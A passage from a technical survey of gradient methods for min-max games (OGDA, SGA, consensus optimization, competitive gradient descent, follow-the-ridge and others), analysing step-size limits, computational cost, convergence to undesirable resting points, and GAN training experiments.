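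OGDA takes more work because of its memory. With s = ηα, each multiplier m satisfies m² = (1 − 2is)m + is, and the larger solution has

```
|m|²  =  ½ (1 + √(1 − 4s²))       for s up to ½
|m|²  =  2s² + s√(4s² − 1)        for s above ½
```

The second expression reaches 1 at s = 1/√3 (about 0.577). The exact conditions in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* give the same threshold for the usual OGDA weights, and ηα < 2/3 if the players take turns.

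OGDA's step-size limit is much tighter than the limit for its first-order expansion. On a bilinear game, the expansion v − ηJv is the LCGD direction, which is stable up to ηα = 1. Extragradient follows this expansion exactly, so it has the same limit. OGDA estimates Jv from its previous step, and the estimate becomes poor when the players turn a long way between steps. OGDA converges fastest at ηα = ½, where each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium to 71% of its previous value, but a 16% larger step size makes it diverge.

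### What retuning can recover

A test with one fixed η and γ measures how sensitive each rule is to the step size, not how fast it can converge at its best settings. At α = 3, each step of OGDA leaves 71% of the remaining distance when η is 1/6 instead of 0.2, while each step of CGD at η = 0.2 leaves 86%. At α = 6, each step of SGA with γ = 1 and η = 0.027 leaves 16%, compared with 64% for CGD.

Schäfer and Anandkumar's main reply is that nobody knows the right step size in advance. Users have to find it by trial and error, and a game has no single number that reliably shows progress the way the loss does in minimisation.

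Retuning also works less well when one game contains several strengths of interaction. For f = x₁y₁ + 6x₂y₂, SGA with γ = 1 and η = 0.027 still leaves 16% of the distance per step in the strong pair of variables, but it leaves 97% in the weak pair. CGD with η = 1 leaves 16% and 71%, respectively. On a bilinear game, the size of SGA's multiplier per step for strength σ is at least |1 − ηγσ²|, so for any product ηγ, one of the two strengths here has a multiplier of size at least (36 − 1)/(36 + 1), or about 0.946.

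Let R be the ratio of the strongest to the weakest interaction. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* finds the best tuning of several rules when R is large. Extragradient with a freely chosen trial step, which is the same as SGA on these games, can reduce the distance to the solution by a fraction of about 2/R² per step. Simultaneous OGDA with a free correction weight reduces it by about 1/(6R²), and the alternating version by about 1/R². Tuning therefore changes the constant, but the number of steps stays proportional to R².

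### Counting the work in a step

Schäfer and Anandkumar count "forward passes" per step:

| Rule | Forward passes per step |
|---|---|
| OGDA | 2 |
| SGA | 4 |
| Consensus | 6 |
| CGD | 4, plus 2 per iteration of the inner solver |

These numbers are consistent with counting one pass for each player's gradient and one for each Hessian-vector product. SGA computes two gradients and two mixed products, and consensus optimization computes these plus two pure products. The fixed part of CGD's count includes one mixed product to set up the linear system and one to compute the second player's reply.

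A CGD step with ten inner iterations thus takes 24 passes, as many as twelve OGDA steps. Azizian and colleagues count more computation for each Hessian-vector product, and by their count the step would take 46 gradient evaluations, as many as 23 OGDA steps.

On f = αxy, the linear system is a single equation, so one iteration solves it and CGD takes six passes. At α = 1 and η = 0.2, OGDA makes the same progress with a third as many passes. With several variables, the number of passes CGD needs depends on how hard the system is to solve.

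### On a bilinear game, the solve is the whole problem

For f = xᵀBy, CGD's linear system for the first player's move p becomes

```
(I + η² BBᵀ) p  =  −η (∇_x f + η B ∇_y f)
```

If we divide the equation by η² and let η grow, it approaches BBᵀp = −B∇_y f. Since ∇_y f = Bᵀx, the solution is p = −x when B is invertible, and the player moves straight to the equilibrium. A single CGD step with a large enough η therefore solves the game to any accuracy. But the equilibrium of a bilinear game is itself the solution of a linear system, and CGD's inner solver has to solve that system to compute the step.

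The condition number of the matrix is (1 + η²σ_max²)/(1 + η²σ_min²), where σ_max and σ_min are the strongest and weakest interactions. It rises towards R² as η grows, and the number of conjugate gradient iterations rises roughly with its square root, towards a multiple of R. Suppose the strengths range from 1 to 100, so that R = 100, and the players want to reduce their distance to 1% of its starting value. The standard worst-case bound for conjugate gradient, with an inner accuracy of one part in a million, gives:

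| η | CGD steps | Inner iterations per step | Total inner iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92,000 | 9 | 830,000 |
| 0.1 | 926 | 73 | 68,000 |
| 1 | 14 | 513 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 2 | 722 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 1 | 726 | 730 |

With η just below its limit, OGDA takes about 280,000 steps and 570,000 passes. CGD takes about two million passes with η = 0.01, though a looser inner tolerance would narrow the gap with OGDA. With η = 100, CGD takes about 1,500 passes.

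The reduction in computation comes from conjugate gradient, whose iteration count grows with R rather than R². A user who knew the game was bilinear could call conjugate gradient once instead of running CGD. In other games the mixed derivatives change as the players move, so CGD has to solve a new system at each step, and the pure second derivatives again limit η.

Approximating the solve with less computation does not give the same saving. One approximation repeatedly replaces a guess z with (old point) − ηv(z), and extragradient stops after two rounds of this. Azizian and colleagues point out that the guesses converge only if η is below about 1/L, where L is the largest rate at which v changes, so more rounds do not allow longer steps. They also prove that for any fixed number k of gradient evaluations per step, there are bilinear games on which a rule that uses only the last point removes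 at most a fraction of about k³/(2πR²) of the error per step. An inner solve can therefore improve on the R² dependence only if its number of iterations can grow with the difficulty of the game.

### Estimating a covariance matrix

Schäfer and Anandkumar also measured progress against computation on a non-bilinear game from Daskalakis and colleagues. The data come from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with covariance UUᵀ, where U has random Gaussian entries. The generator adjusts a matrix V so that VVᵀ matches UUᵀ, and the discriminator chooses a matrix W of weights on the entries of the difference between UUᵀ and VVᵀ.

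The experiments used OGDA, SGA, consensus optimization and CGD with d = 20, 40 and 60, so each player had between 400 and 3,600 variables. The step sizes were 0.005, 0.025, 0.1 and 0.4, and γ was always 1. All runs started near the solution, with random errors of up to 0.5 in every entry of V and W.

At equal step sizes, CGD reduced the error about as fast per forward pass as OGDA. As η increased, the other methods began to diverge while CGD kept improving, and its best runs were more than twice as fast as theirs. For d = 40 and 60, OGDA with η = 0.005 was the only other method that converged, and it was much slower.

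The bilinear limits explain this pattern. At the solution W is zero, so both players' pure second derivatives vanish and the game is locally bilinear. Its strongest interaction is twice the largest singular value of U, which is about 4√d for a random matrix of this kind:

| d | Strongest interaction | OGDA's limit on η | SGA's limit on η with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
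| 60 | 31 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

For the two larger sizes, η = 0.005 is below OGDA's limit and above SGA's, and 0.025 is above both.

The limits also show that the settings disadvantaged the other methods. With d = 40 and γ = 0.04, SGA would be locally stable for η up to about 0.04, so it should have converged at η = 0.025. OGDA could have used η = 0.02 instead of 0.005. Its progress on a bilinear game grows with the square of the step size, so the larger step would have made it about 16 times as fast in the directions with weak interaction. CGD's lead could shrink greatly or disappear against well-tuned competitors. Its practical advantage is that it worked at all four step sizes without tuning.

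Noise removed most of CGD's speed advantage in a second set of runs with d = 20, where each step estimated the covariance from a fresh sample of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 points. The sampling error soon dominated, and the other methods reduced the error faster at first. CGD's final accuracy was not much better, but its paths were smoother and it was again the only method that never diverged. Schäfer and Anandkumar suggest a looser tolerance for the inner solve, since high precision is not worth the extra computation when the gradients are noisy.

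### SGA and OGDA over a range of step sizes

SGA's developers compared it with OGDA, which they called optimistic mirror descent, on the game f = xᵀy. They varied η from 0.01 to 1.75 and kept γ at 1. Each run lasted at most 250 steps and counted as converged if the average absolute loss over the last ten steps was below 0.01.

OGDA met this standard only for η between 0.3 and 1.2, while SGA met it over a much wider range. However, OGDA took fewer steps than SGA when each used its best step size.

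The reported range of step sizes does not fit the stated game. With an interaction strength of 1, OGDA diverges at step sizes above 0.577, so it could not have converged at 1.2. A strength of ½ fits all the results, perhaps because the code scaled the loss. At that strength, the largest stable step size is 1.15 for OGDA and 1.6 for SGA. At their best step sizes, each OGDA step leaves 71% of the distance to the equilibrium, and each SGA step leaves 89%.

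OGDA diverges when η is above its working range. Below that range it still converges, but too slowly to finish within the step limit. On a bilinear game, OGDA's progress per step shrinks in proportion to η², while SGA's shrinks only in proportion to η because γ stays at 1. At interaction strength ½, SGA with η = 0.05 is about as fast as OGDA with η = 0.3.

A second test used four players with one variable each, where every pair of players interacted with strength 1. The developers ran it with no curvature and with a curvature of 0.01 for each player, for at most 5,000 steps. OGDA was much slower than SGA at every step size and diverged at step sizes above 0.22.

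In this game A has eigenvalues ±2.41i and ±0.41i. The larger pair limits the step size to about 0.24 for OGDA, close to the observed 0.22, and about 0.29 for SGA. The smaller pair determines how fast the methods converge. At η = 0.2 without curvature, each step in that pair's directions removes 3.1% of the remaining distance with SGA and only 0.35% with OGDA. An SGA step takes twice as many passes as an OGDA step, so SGA makes more than four times as much progress per pass.

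### Proven rates

Results from experiments with a few step sizes depend on the experimenter's choices. Worst-case theorems avoid this, but they cover the rules unevenly. Shugart and Altschuler collect the known rates for several rules. The table below gives the order of the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε, where κ is L/μ and μ is the smallest curvature of either player. Accuracy is measured by distance to the solution for bilinear and strongly convex-concave games, and by the squared gradient for convex-concave games. The bilinear entry for consensus optimization comes from a theorem by Azizian and colleagues.

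| Rule | Bilinear | Convex-concave | Strongly convex-concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | no convergence | no convergence | κ² log(1/ε) |
| Alternating GDA | no convergence | no convergence | κ^1.5 log(1/ε) |
| OGDA, extragradient | R² log(1/ε) | 1/ε | κ log(1/ε) |
| GDA with negative step sizes | R log(1/ε) | 1/ε (best point) | κ log(1/ε) |
| Consensus | R² log(1/ε) | no general proof | no general proof |

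For strongly convex-concave games, κ log(1/ε) is the best possible order for methods that use only gradients, and OGDA achieves it without computing second derivatives. For bilinear games, the best order is R log(1/ε), which CGD can match with large steps and conjugate gradient.

Shugart and Altschuler's tables do not include SGA or CGD. The general guarantees for SGA are local, and many convex-concave functions are too flat in places to meet the condition for CGD's exponential rate.

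Many games lie between the bilinear and the strongly convex-concave case. Azizian and colleagues prove rates that cover both, using μ together with ρ, the smallest factor by which J stretches a vector. Per step, the following fractions disappear in the worst case, up to a constant factor at the start for OGDA:

```
OGDA (squared distance):          ¼ (μ/L + ρ²/(32L²))
consensus (squared gradient):     (μ² + μρ + ρ²) / (2M)
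```

The OGDA bound assumes η = 1/(4L). The consensus bound requires particular step sizes that depend on μ, ρ and M, where M is the largest rate at which the gradient of ½‖v‖² changes.

In the game f = (a/2)x² + xy − (a/2)y² with a = 0.01, an older bound that uses only curvature guarantees that OGDA removes 0.25% of the squared distance to the solution per step. The combined bound guarantees 1%, and the actual reduction is about 7%. Consensus optimization is guaranteed to remove about 50% per step in this game. But in a quadratic game with no interaction and curvatures between 0.01 and 1, it is guaranteed to remove only 0.015%, compared with 0.25% for OGDA. The consensus bound contains μ only in products with μ or ρ, so it is weak when convergence depends entirely on small curvatures.

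The constant M is also the reason for the gaps in the table. A bounded L does not ensure a bounded M, because the gradient of ½‖v‖² already contains second derivatives and its rate of change contains third derivatives multiplied by v. For example, let

```
f(x, y)  =  x² + cos x + cxy − y² − cos y
```

Both players' curvatures lie between 1 and 3, so f is strongly convex-concave and its gradients change at a bounded rate. Yet without interaction, the second derivative of ½‖v‖² in x is

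```
(2 − cos x)² + (2x − sin x) sin x
```

which swings ever more widely as x grows. No finite M exists, so the theorem does not apply.

Consensus optimization can still converge. With c = 0, for example, the penalty multiplies each player's gradient by a factor between 1 + γ and 1 + 3γ, and the method converges for any small enough η. But there is no proof for all smooth games of this type with interaction. Shugart and Altschuler say that the existing results do not cover smooth convex-concave games, or even smooth strongly convex-concave ones. They hope that their argument for negative step sizes can be adapted, since those steps approximate consensus optimization.

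### Implicit midpoint steps

The midpoint rule from *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (July 2026), which also has no step-size limit on bilinear games, tests the value of an implicit step from another direction. Its halfway point w satisfies

```
w  =  old point − (η/2) v(w)
```

This is a proximal step of size η/2, so w is the point CGD would reach with half the step size. The midpoint rule then continues past w by the same amount, which returns the players to their original distance from the equilibrium. On f = αxy, each step is a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan(ηα/2). A very large η gives almost a half-turn, so the average of the first two points lies close to the solution.

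As with CGD, this apparent one-step solution requires solving a linear system. The method inverts a matrix once, using computation that grows with the cube of the number of variables, and then reuses the inverse. The paper acknowledges that direct linear algebra would solve the unconstrained game, and uses the game as a model for studying how learning rules behave.

Its experiments used random games with 20 variables per player and compared the rules by the gradient at the average of all points visited. The step sizes were 0.5 for the midpoint rule, 0.1 for alternating GDA and 0.025 for OGDA.

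| Budget | Midpoint rule | Alternating GDA | OGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.0198 | 0.0651 | 0.2391 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.0050 | 0.0236 | 0.0745 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.00008 | 0.00038 | 0.00212 |

The time budget includes the matrix inversion, so the gain already accounts for setup time. But the two explicit rules ran with needlessly small steps. The experimenters based their step sizes on the largest interaction such a game could have, 20, and tried only steps smaller than those. The strongest interaction in a random matrix of this kind is typically about 5, which would allow steps of up to about 0.39 for alternating GDA and 0.11 for OGDA. The error of the average is roughly inversely proportional to the step size, so alternating GDA could probably have closed most of the gap with larger steps.

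The computation saved by inverting the matrix only once also depends on the matrix staying fixed. The paper notes that in games where the players choose probabilities, the inverse has to be recomputed whenever the set of actions in use changes. It suggests finding the right set of actions with a rule that needs less computation, and only then switching to the midpoint rule.

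## Which points the rules settle at

A rule that converges over a wider range of step sizes may converge to the wrong point, so it is not always the better choice. A correction to GDA can cause this by holding the players at a resting point that they would leave under GDA, or by canceling the game gradient v and stopping the players where at least one of them could still improve by moving.

### Stopping where the game gradient is not zero

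Consensus optimization steps along (I + γJᵀ)v. If J has −1/γ as an eigenvalue, the matrix I + γJᵀ has no inverse, so the step can be zero even when v is not.

Take f = x + x³/3 − y²/2, which has no resting point because its slope in x, 1 + x², is never zero. Under consensus optimization, the x-player's direction is

```
(1 + x²)(1 + 2γx)
```

With γ = 1, this is zero at x = −½, positive to its right and negative to its left. Small enough steps therefore lead to (−½, 0), where the slope is still 1.25.

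The eigenvalue test does not cover such points, because v is not zero there. In this example, the third derivative of f, which the test does not use, makes the point attracting.

SGA, CGD and OGDA do not have this fault in min-max games. When OGDA is at rest, the current and previous gradients are equal, so its direction is just v.

Mescheder and colleagues (2018) warn that consensus optimization can introduce new attracting points. They expect these to cause little trouble in simple examples but more in deep networks. They add that Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty, which uses only the discriminator's gradient and affects only the generator, might behave better at resting points that are not local Nash equilibria.

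### Both players at their worst choice

If S is negative definite at a resting point, f curves downwards for the minimising player and upwards for the maximising one, so each player is at its worst choice nearby. Every eigenvalue of J also has a negative real part, so GDA moves away from the point at every step size.

Schäfer and Anandkumar test whether the corrections preserve this behaviour on f = α(−x² + y²), again with η = 0.2 and γ = 1. The players do not interact, and both eigenvalues of J are λ = −2α. A good rule should have multipliers greater than 1 in absolute value.

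| Rule | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA, SGA, LCGD, CGD | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| OGDA (larger multiplier) | 1.54 | 3 | 5.35 |
| Consensus | 0.6 | −5 | −25.4 |

At α = 1, consensus optimization converges to the origin and all the other rules move away from it. The pure term causes this by contributing γλ² = 4 to the eigenvalue, which outweighs the −2 from the plain gradient.

At α = 3 and α = 6, consensus optimization diverges too. Because f is quadratic, each step multiplies the displacement from the origin by the same number whatever its size, so either every starting point converges or only the origin does. Schäfer and Anandkumar's explanation, that the origin's radius of attraction has shrunk and no longer includes their starting point, (0.5, 0.5), therefore cannot be right.

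At α = 3, each step towards the origin overshoots and ends five times as far away on the other side. With η below 1/15, consensus optimization would converge to the origin again. Stronger curvature makes the underlying problem worse, since with small steps any γ above 1/(2α) makes the origin attracting, and this threshold falls as α grows.

Letcher and colleagues find the same threshold in a game where both players minimise −(κ/2)(x² + y²). When γ is above 1/κ, consensus optimization with small steps takes the players to the global maximum of their shared loss. Letcher and colleagues propose aligned consensus optimization as a remedy, which gives the correction the sign of vᵀSv. In the test with α = 1, this sign is negative and the multiplier becomes 2.2, so the players move away from the fixed point. Like SGA's sign rule, aligned consensus optimization needs an extra convention for bilinear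 games, and it does not remove the pure term's effect on uneven curvature.

### How interaction holds players at a bad point

The concave-convex test makes the rules without a pure term look safe, but only because it contains no interaction. Consider

```
f  =  −0.05x² + 1.5xy + 0.05y²
```

Both players are again at their worst choice at the origin. The eigenvalues of J are −0.1 ± 1.5i, a weak outward push combined with a fast rotation. With η = γ = 0.2, the largest multipliers have these sizes:

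| Rule | Size | Behaviour at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1.06 | leaves |
| SGA, LCGD | 0.98 | converges |
| Consensus | 0.98 | converges |
| CGD | 0.98 | converges |
| OGDA | 0.97 | converges |

All four corrections now converge to a point that both players should leave. The mixed term causes this by adding γc² = 0.45 to the real part of SGA's eigenvalues, which raises it from −0.1 to 0.35. The pure term hardly matters here, contributing only 0.002 in consensus optimization.

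The mixed term shrinks the game gradient, which is zero at every resting point, so it can pull the players toward bad resting points as well as good ones. On f = xy the only resting point is the solution, so the pull always helps. In other games it can do harm, which is why SGA has its sign rule.

Smaller steps help some of the rules. In CGD, LCGD and OGDA the correction shrinks with η, and all three leave the origin once η is below about 0.09. SGA and consensus optimization with γ fixed at 0.2 still converge to it, however small η is. For CGD, the exact condition for converging to this point is

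```
η  >  2|a| / (c² − a²)        with a = −0.1 and c = 1.5
```

Above that threshold, the multiplier keeps shrinking as η grows. Larger steps therefore make CGD more likely to settle at a bad point, and to get there faster, even though its tolerance of large steps is its main advantage on bilinear games.

GDA can also settle at a point that is bad for one player, as it does on f = x² + 2xy + y²/2. In the general form that Mazumdar and colleagues give, the Jacobian at such a point has rows (a, c) and (−c, −b) with a and b positive, and GDA with small steps converges to the point from nearby if b < a and c² > ab. The corrections can do worse, settling even where both players' curvatures push outwards.

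### OGDA can settle wherever GDA does

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, proved a general relation between GDA and OGDA. For small enough steps,

```
local Nash equilibria  ⊂  stable points of GDA  ⊂  stable points of OGDA
```

The paper calls local Nash equilibria "local min-max" points and counts a point as stable if no multiplier has magnitude greater than 1. The theorem assumes that f is twice differentiable and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The first inclusion also requires that J has no eigenvalue with zero real part at the equilibrium. Points that meet the strict conditions for a local Nash equilibrium always satisfy this requirement, but the origin of f = xy does not. The second inclusion holds for every η below 1/(2L).

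Both inclusions are strict. For the first, Daskalakis and Panageas give f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy. At the origin, x = 0 is the x-player's worst choice against y = 0, but the eigenvalues of J are 0.2 and 0.55, so GDA converges there. Both eigenvalues are real, so the interaction between the players can stabilise a bad point without making them circle it.

The second inclusion can be illustrated with f = xy, where the solution is stable for OGDA but not for GDA. Another example is f = ½x² + ½y² + 4xy, where the point that only OGDA finds stable is the y-player's worst choice. The eigenvalues at that point are ±3.87i, so GDA spirals away from it, while OGDA converges to it for η below about 0.15.

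Both examples have eigenvalues with zero real part. This matters because, as η goes to zero, OGDA and GDA behave alike at any point whose eigenvalues have non-zero real parts. They differ more at practical step sizes. For example, the origin of the previous game, with eigenvalues −0.1 ± 1.5i, is unstable under both rules by the small-step definition, but OGDA converges to it at η = 0.2, well within the limit of 1/(2L).

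Daskalakis and Panageas also built a polynomial game with several kinds of resting point and ran both rules from 10,000 random starts. Their text and table give different coordinates for some points, so the rows here use the table's classification.

| Where the run ended | GDA | OGDA |
|---|---|---|
| Local Nash equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| Not an equilibrium, stable under both rules | 19% | 29% |
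| Not an equilibrium, stable only under OGDA | 0% | 25.8% |
| No convergence | 3% | 9.8% |

OGDA reached the equilibrium less than half as often as GDA and ended at a wrong point in more than half of its runs. The designers deliberately put those points into the game, so the percentages do not measure how common the problem is in other games. In a second test, they planted an equilibrium in a random polynomial with five variables per player. OGDA reached it from 87% of the starts and GDA from 79.3%.

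### Rules that converge only to Nash points

Mazumdar and colleagues designed a rule, local symplectic surgery, whose only attracting points are local Nash equilibria. The direction is

```
½ ( v + Jᵀ (JᵀJ + εI)⁻¹ Jᵀ v )
```

Here ε is a small number that depends on the current point. It keeps the inverse well defined and falls to zero where v is zero. If J is invertible and ε is zero, the direction becomes ½(v + JᵀJ⁻¹v). Close to a resting point, v is approximately Jd, where d is the displacement, so J⁻¹v is approximately d and

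```
½ (Jd + Jᵀd)  =  Sd
```

The correction removes A entirely, so each player responds only to its own curvature. With small steps, a point attracts nearby players exactly when it meets the strict conditions for a local Nash equilibrium. The players do not circle, because the eigenvalues of S are real. For f = −0.05x² + 1.5xy + 0.05y² with η = 0.2, each step multiplies the players' distance from the origin by 1.02, so they move away from it.

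SGA and consensus optimization use the interaction to pull players inwards, whereas local symplectic surgery removes its effect. On f = xy, where S is zero, the two halves of local symplectic surgery's direction cancel everywhere if ε = 0, so the players never move. If ε is positive, they follow a small multiple of v and spiral outwards as under GDA. The rule fails on this standard example, which the four corrections can solve. The theorem excludes this game because it assumes that no resting point has an eigenvalue with zero real part.

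The theorem also assumes that the correction never equals −v, since that would create a new resting point. Mazumdar and colleagues consider this a mild assumption in high dimensions and show that a time-varying term can make it unnecessary.

To avoid inverting a matrix, the practical version keeps an extra vector u and updates it by gradient descent on

```
‖Ju − v‖² + ε‖u‖²
```

while the players step along ½(v + Jᵀu). This takes Jacobian-vector products, as SGA and consensus optimization do. The convergence argument requires u to change on a faster time scale than the players and all the iterates to stay bounded.

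In a test game with one variable per player, GDA converged to one of four attracting points, depending on where it started. Three of these were local Nash equilibria, and the new rule converged only to those three. Near the fourth point, the practical version began to oscillate as GDA does, but moved away once u had caught up.

The guarantee is local, and Mazumdar and colleagues note that the players could still cycle, and may diverge if the game has no local Nash equilibrium or if they never come near one. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes another rule that converges only to local Nash equilibria. It proves that the rule converges at a geometric rate near the solution, and extends the method to convex constraints, including constraints that link the two players' variables.

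### When one player moves first

A local Nash equilibrium is a solution to a game in which the players move at the same time. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, argue that GAN training is better described as a game in which the generator commits to x and the discriminator then replies. The corresponding solution to this sequential game is a local minimax point. At such a point, y is a local maximum of f for the given x, and x is a local minimum of f(x, r(x)), where r(x) is the y-player's best local reply.

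For example, take f = −3x² + 4xy − y². If y stays fixed, the x-player can lower f by moving either way from the origin, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But the best reply is r(x) = 2x, and

```
f(x, 2x)  =  −3x² + 8x² − 4x²  =  x²
```

The origin is a local minimax point because any move by x away from it raises f once y has made its best reply. GDA moves away from the origin because both eigenvalues of J are −2. GDA would converge there if y's step size were more than three times x's.

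In Wang and colleagues' test on this game, SGA and consensus optimization reached the origin, while GDA, OGDA and extragradient diverged. With small steps, SGA's mixed term makes the origin attracting if γ is above 1/8. Reaching the origin is a mistake by the Nash standard but a success if x moves first. In the concave-convex test and the interaction example, the result is a mistake even if x moves first, because the y-player is at a minimum instead of a maximum.

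Wang and colleagues' own rule, follow-the-ridge, leaves the x-player's GDA step unchanged and adds a term to the y-player's:

```
new x  =  x − η ∇_x f
new y  =  y + η ∇_y f + η (D_yy f)⁻¹ (D_yx f) ∇_x f
```

When x moves by a small amount p, the best reply moves by −(D_yy f)⁻¹(D_yx f)p. The extra term is this movement for p = −η∇_x f, so the y-player follows its best reply as x moves. The set of best replies forms a ridge in the graph of f, hence the name. At a resting point, the multipliers are 1 − η times the eigenvalues of two symmetric matrices:

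```
−D_yy f        and        D_xx f − D_xy f (D_yy f)⁻¹ D_yx f
```

Both matrices are positive definite exactly when the point satisfies the strict conditions for a local minimax point. With small steps, the rule therefore converges to these points and to no others where v = 0. It converges without circling because the multipliers are real, so ordinary positive momentum can speed it up. Such momentum cannot speed up GDA on games with strong rotation.

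On f = −3x² + 4xy − y² with η = 0.1, both of follow-the-ridge's multipliers are 0.8, so the players converge to the origin. On f = 3x² + 4xy + y², where the origin is the y-player's worst choice, one multiplier is 1.2 and the players move away from it. All the other rules in Wang and colleagues' test converged to the origin in this second game. In a third game with a more complicated f, follow-the-ridge reached the local minimax point while the other rules circled it.

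Follow-the-ridge depends on the discriminator's pure second derivatives, which Schäfer and Anandkumar regard as unreliable in neural networks. It also requires D_yy f to be invertible, so the rule is undefined on f = xy. For GANs, Wang and colleagues add a small penalty on the discriminator's weights to help make D_yy f invertible, and they solve a linear system at each step. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) applies the rule outside GANs, to train a quantum generative model.

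### Why no rule can always succeed

The guarantees for these rules are local, and there is a limit to how far they can be extended. In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020), Letcher constructs a two-player game whose only resting point is locally the worst choice for both players. Both losses grow without limit far from the origin, which would guarantee a minimum if there were only one loss. In this game, a rule that avoids such points has nowhere to converge, so it must cycle or diverge.

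Letcher then alters the game inside a very small ball so that its only resting point becomes a good one, with a positive definite S. The game is unchanged outside the ball, so the players can't detect the solution until they enter the ball. For any rule that avoids worst points, shrinking the ball can make the chance of finding the solution from a random start as low as desired.

The players in these games have separate losses, whereas in a min-max game the losses are f and −f. These cannot both grow without limit, so the construction does not apply directly. But some min-max games, such as f = −x² + y², also have no good resting point. Non-convergence is the right outcome there, but an experiment that counts only convergence as success would score it as a failure.

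### Whether such stabilisation helps GANs

Mazumdar and colleagues treat local Nash equilibria as the right goal for GANs, since the ideal generator and discriminator form one. They would accept slower convergence to avoid settling at other points. Letcher and colleagues instead count the origin of f = x³ + xy as a solution, even though it is not a local Nash equilibrium. The x-player, who minimizes f, can lower it at first by moving left, but the y-player then lowers y, which makes xy positive and soon raises f above its value at the origin.

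Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar go further in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* and dispute the usual account of GANs, in which the generator minimises a distance between real and generated pictures, as measured by the best possible discriminator. They argue that an unrestricted discriminator can always find some flaw, even one that no person could see, and so give the generator the maximum loss. Good and bad generators would then score the same. Gradient penalties limit how sharply the discriminator can react to small changes in a picture, but choosing the right limit would require a measure of distance that matches human vision, and nobody has one.

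Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar think GANs work because the discriminator never reaches its optimum. Both networks keep moving, and this competition stabilises points that one network would leave if it trained alone. The origin of f = x² + 2xy + y²/2 is such a point. If y is the discriminator, it would move away from the origin on its own, and that move could correspond to exploiting an invisible flaw. CGD strengthens this stabilising effect, which they consider an advantage.

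This argument can justify the mixed term but not the pure one. Consensus optimization converges to the worst point of f = −x² + y² even though the players do not interact, so competition cannot be the reason it converges there. The argument also does not imply that every point stabilised by competition is good, because the mixed term has the same effect whether the generator's pictures are realistic or poor.

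Wang and colleagues cite evidence that generators that perform well tend to be near saddle points of their own loss, not at minima. This counts against the Nash standard but fits both alternatives for GANs. The alternatives still disagree about the discriminator. A local minimax point requires it to be at a local maximum of f, whereas Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar think GANs work better when it is not.

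## Results from training neural networks

Most network experiments with the four corrections date from 2017 to 2019. The tasks were small, each rule's developers ran the tests themselves, and nearly all the tests combined the rule with an adaptive optimizer. The results show that a correction can help a GAN train, but not which rule works better than another. Some of the reported gains also have explanations other than the second-derivative terms.

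### Clusters of points in the plane

In a common small test, the generator must learn to reproduce several tight clusters of points in the plane. With GDA, the generator often puts all its samples on one cluster (mode collapse), then moves to another when the discriminator learns to detect them.

Mescheder and colleagues trained networks on data from eight clusters on a circle of radius 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. They ran consensus optimization with γ = 10 for 20,000 steps and compared it with GDA at the same step size. GDA kept jumping between clusters, while consensus optimization converged smoothly to the whole distribution.

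In the tests published with SGA, each rule ran for 8,000 steps on data with sixteen clusters in a four-by-four grid. Under GDA, the generator's output collapsed and later moved from cluster to cluster. SGA reached the correct distribution, and did so slightly sooner when the sign rule was used for γ. Consensus optimization did about as well as SGA, so its pure term caused no visible harm in this test.

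Schäfer and Anandkumar compared all four corrections, but on only two clusters, about 0.77 apart and each with a standard deviation of 0.1. They set γ = 1 for SGA and consensus optimization and tried four step sizes. CGD split its samples roughly evenly between the clusters in every run. The other three rules cycled for a while and then diverged, either sending all the samples far away or shrinking the generator's output to zero. Lowering their step size to 0.001 did not help.

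| Test | Hidden layers in each network | Step size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 8 clusters | 4 of 16 units | 0.0001 | GDA |
| SGA, 16 clusters | 6 of 384 units | chosen from 0.00001 to 0.0005 | GDA, consensus |
| CGD, 2 clusters | 4 of 128 units | 0.005 to 0.4, and 0.001 for the other rules | SGA, consensus, OGDA |

All three tests used RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly η per step, however small its gradient is. In the 128-unit layers of the two-cluster test, the weights start at a typical size of 1/√128, or about 0.09. With η = 0.4, one step can change a weight by more than four times its typical starting size.

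The smallest step size tried for the other rules in the two-cluster test was 0.001, which is ten times the step size in the consensus test and twice the largest in the SGA search. The test therefore never ran SGA or consensus optimization in the range their developers used. Schäfer and Anandkumar say they do not rule out success with better tuning. Their narrower claim, that CGD is less sensitive to the step size, fits its update rule, because the matrix inverse shortens the steps wherever the players interact strongly.

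The tuning was uneven in the SGA test too. SGA's developers chose step sizes by looking at the samples after 8,000 steps. This is reasonable for pictures of clusters, but it produces no score that others can compare. They also did not include OGDA.

### Repeating the CGD experiments

Kishan (2020), in *Reproducibility Challenge NeurIPS 2019 Report on "Competitive Gradient Descent"*, repeated the CGD experiments. Kishan wrote a PyTorch implementation but also credits the original code, so the check was not fully independent. As in the original two-cluster experiment, CGD fitted both clusters, and the other rules diverged at every step size, including 0.001. Kishan kept the original range of step sizes, so the replication confirms the results at those settings but does not show that the comparison was fair.

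Kishan did vary γ in the simple games. On f = 3xy with η = 0.2, SGA and consensus optimization only oscillate at γ = 1, but Kishan found that they converge at γ = 0.5. This matches the formula for their multipliers, and each step then leaves 61% of the distance to the solution, compared with 86% for CGD. On f = 6xy, no value of γ helped, as expected, because ηα is above SGA's limit.

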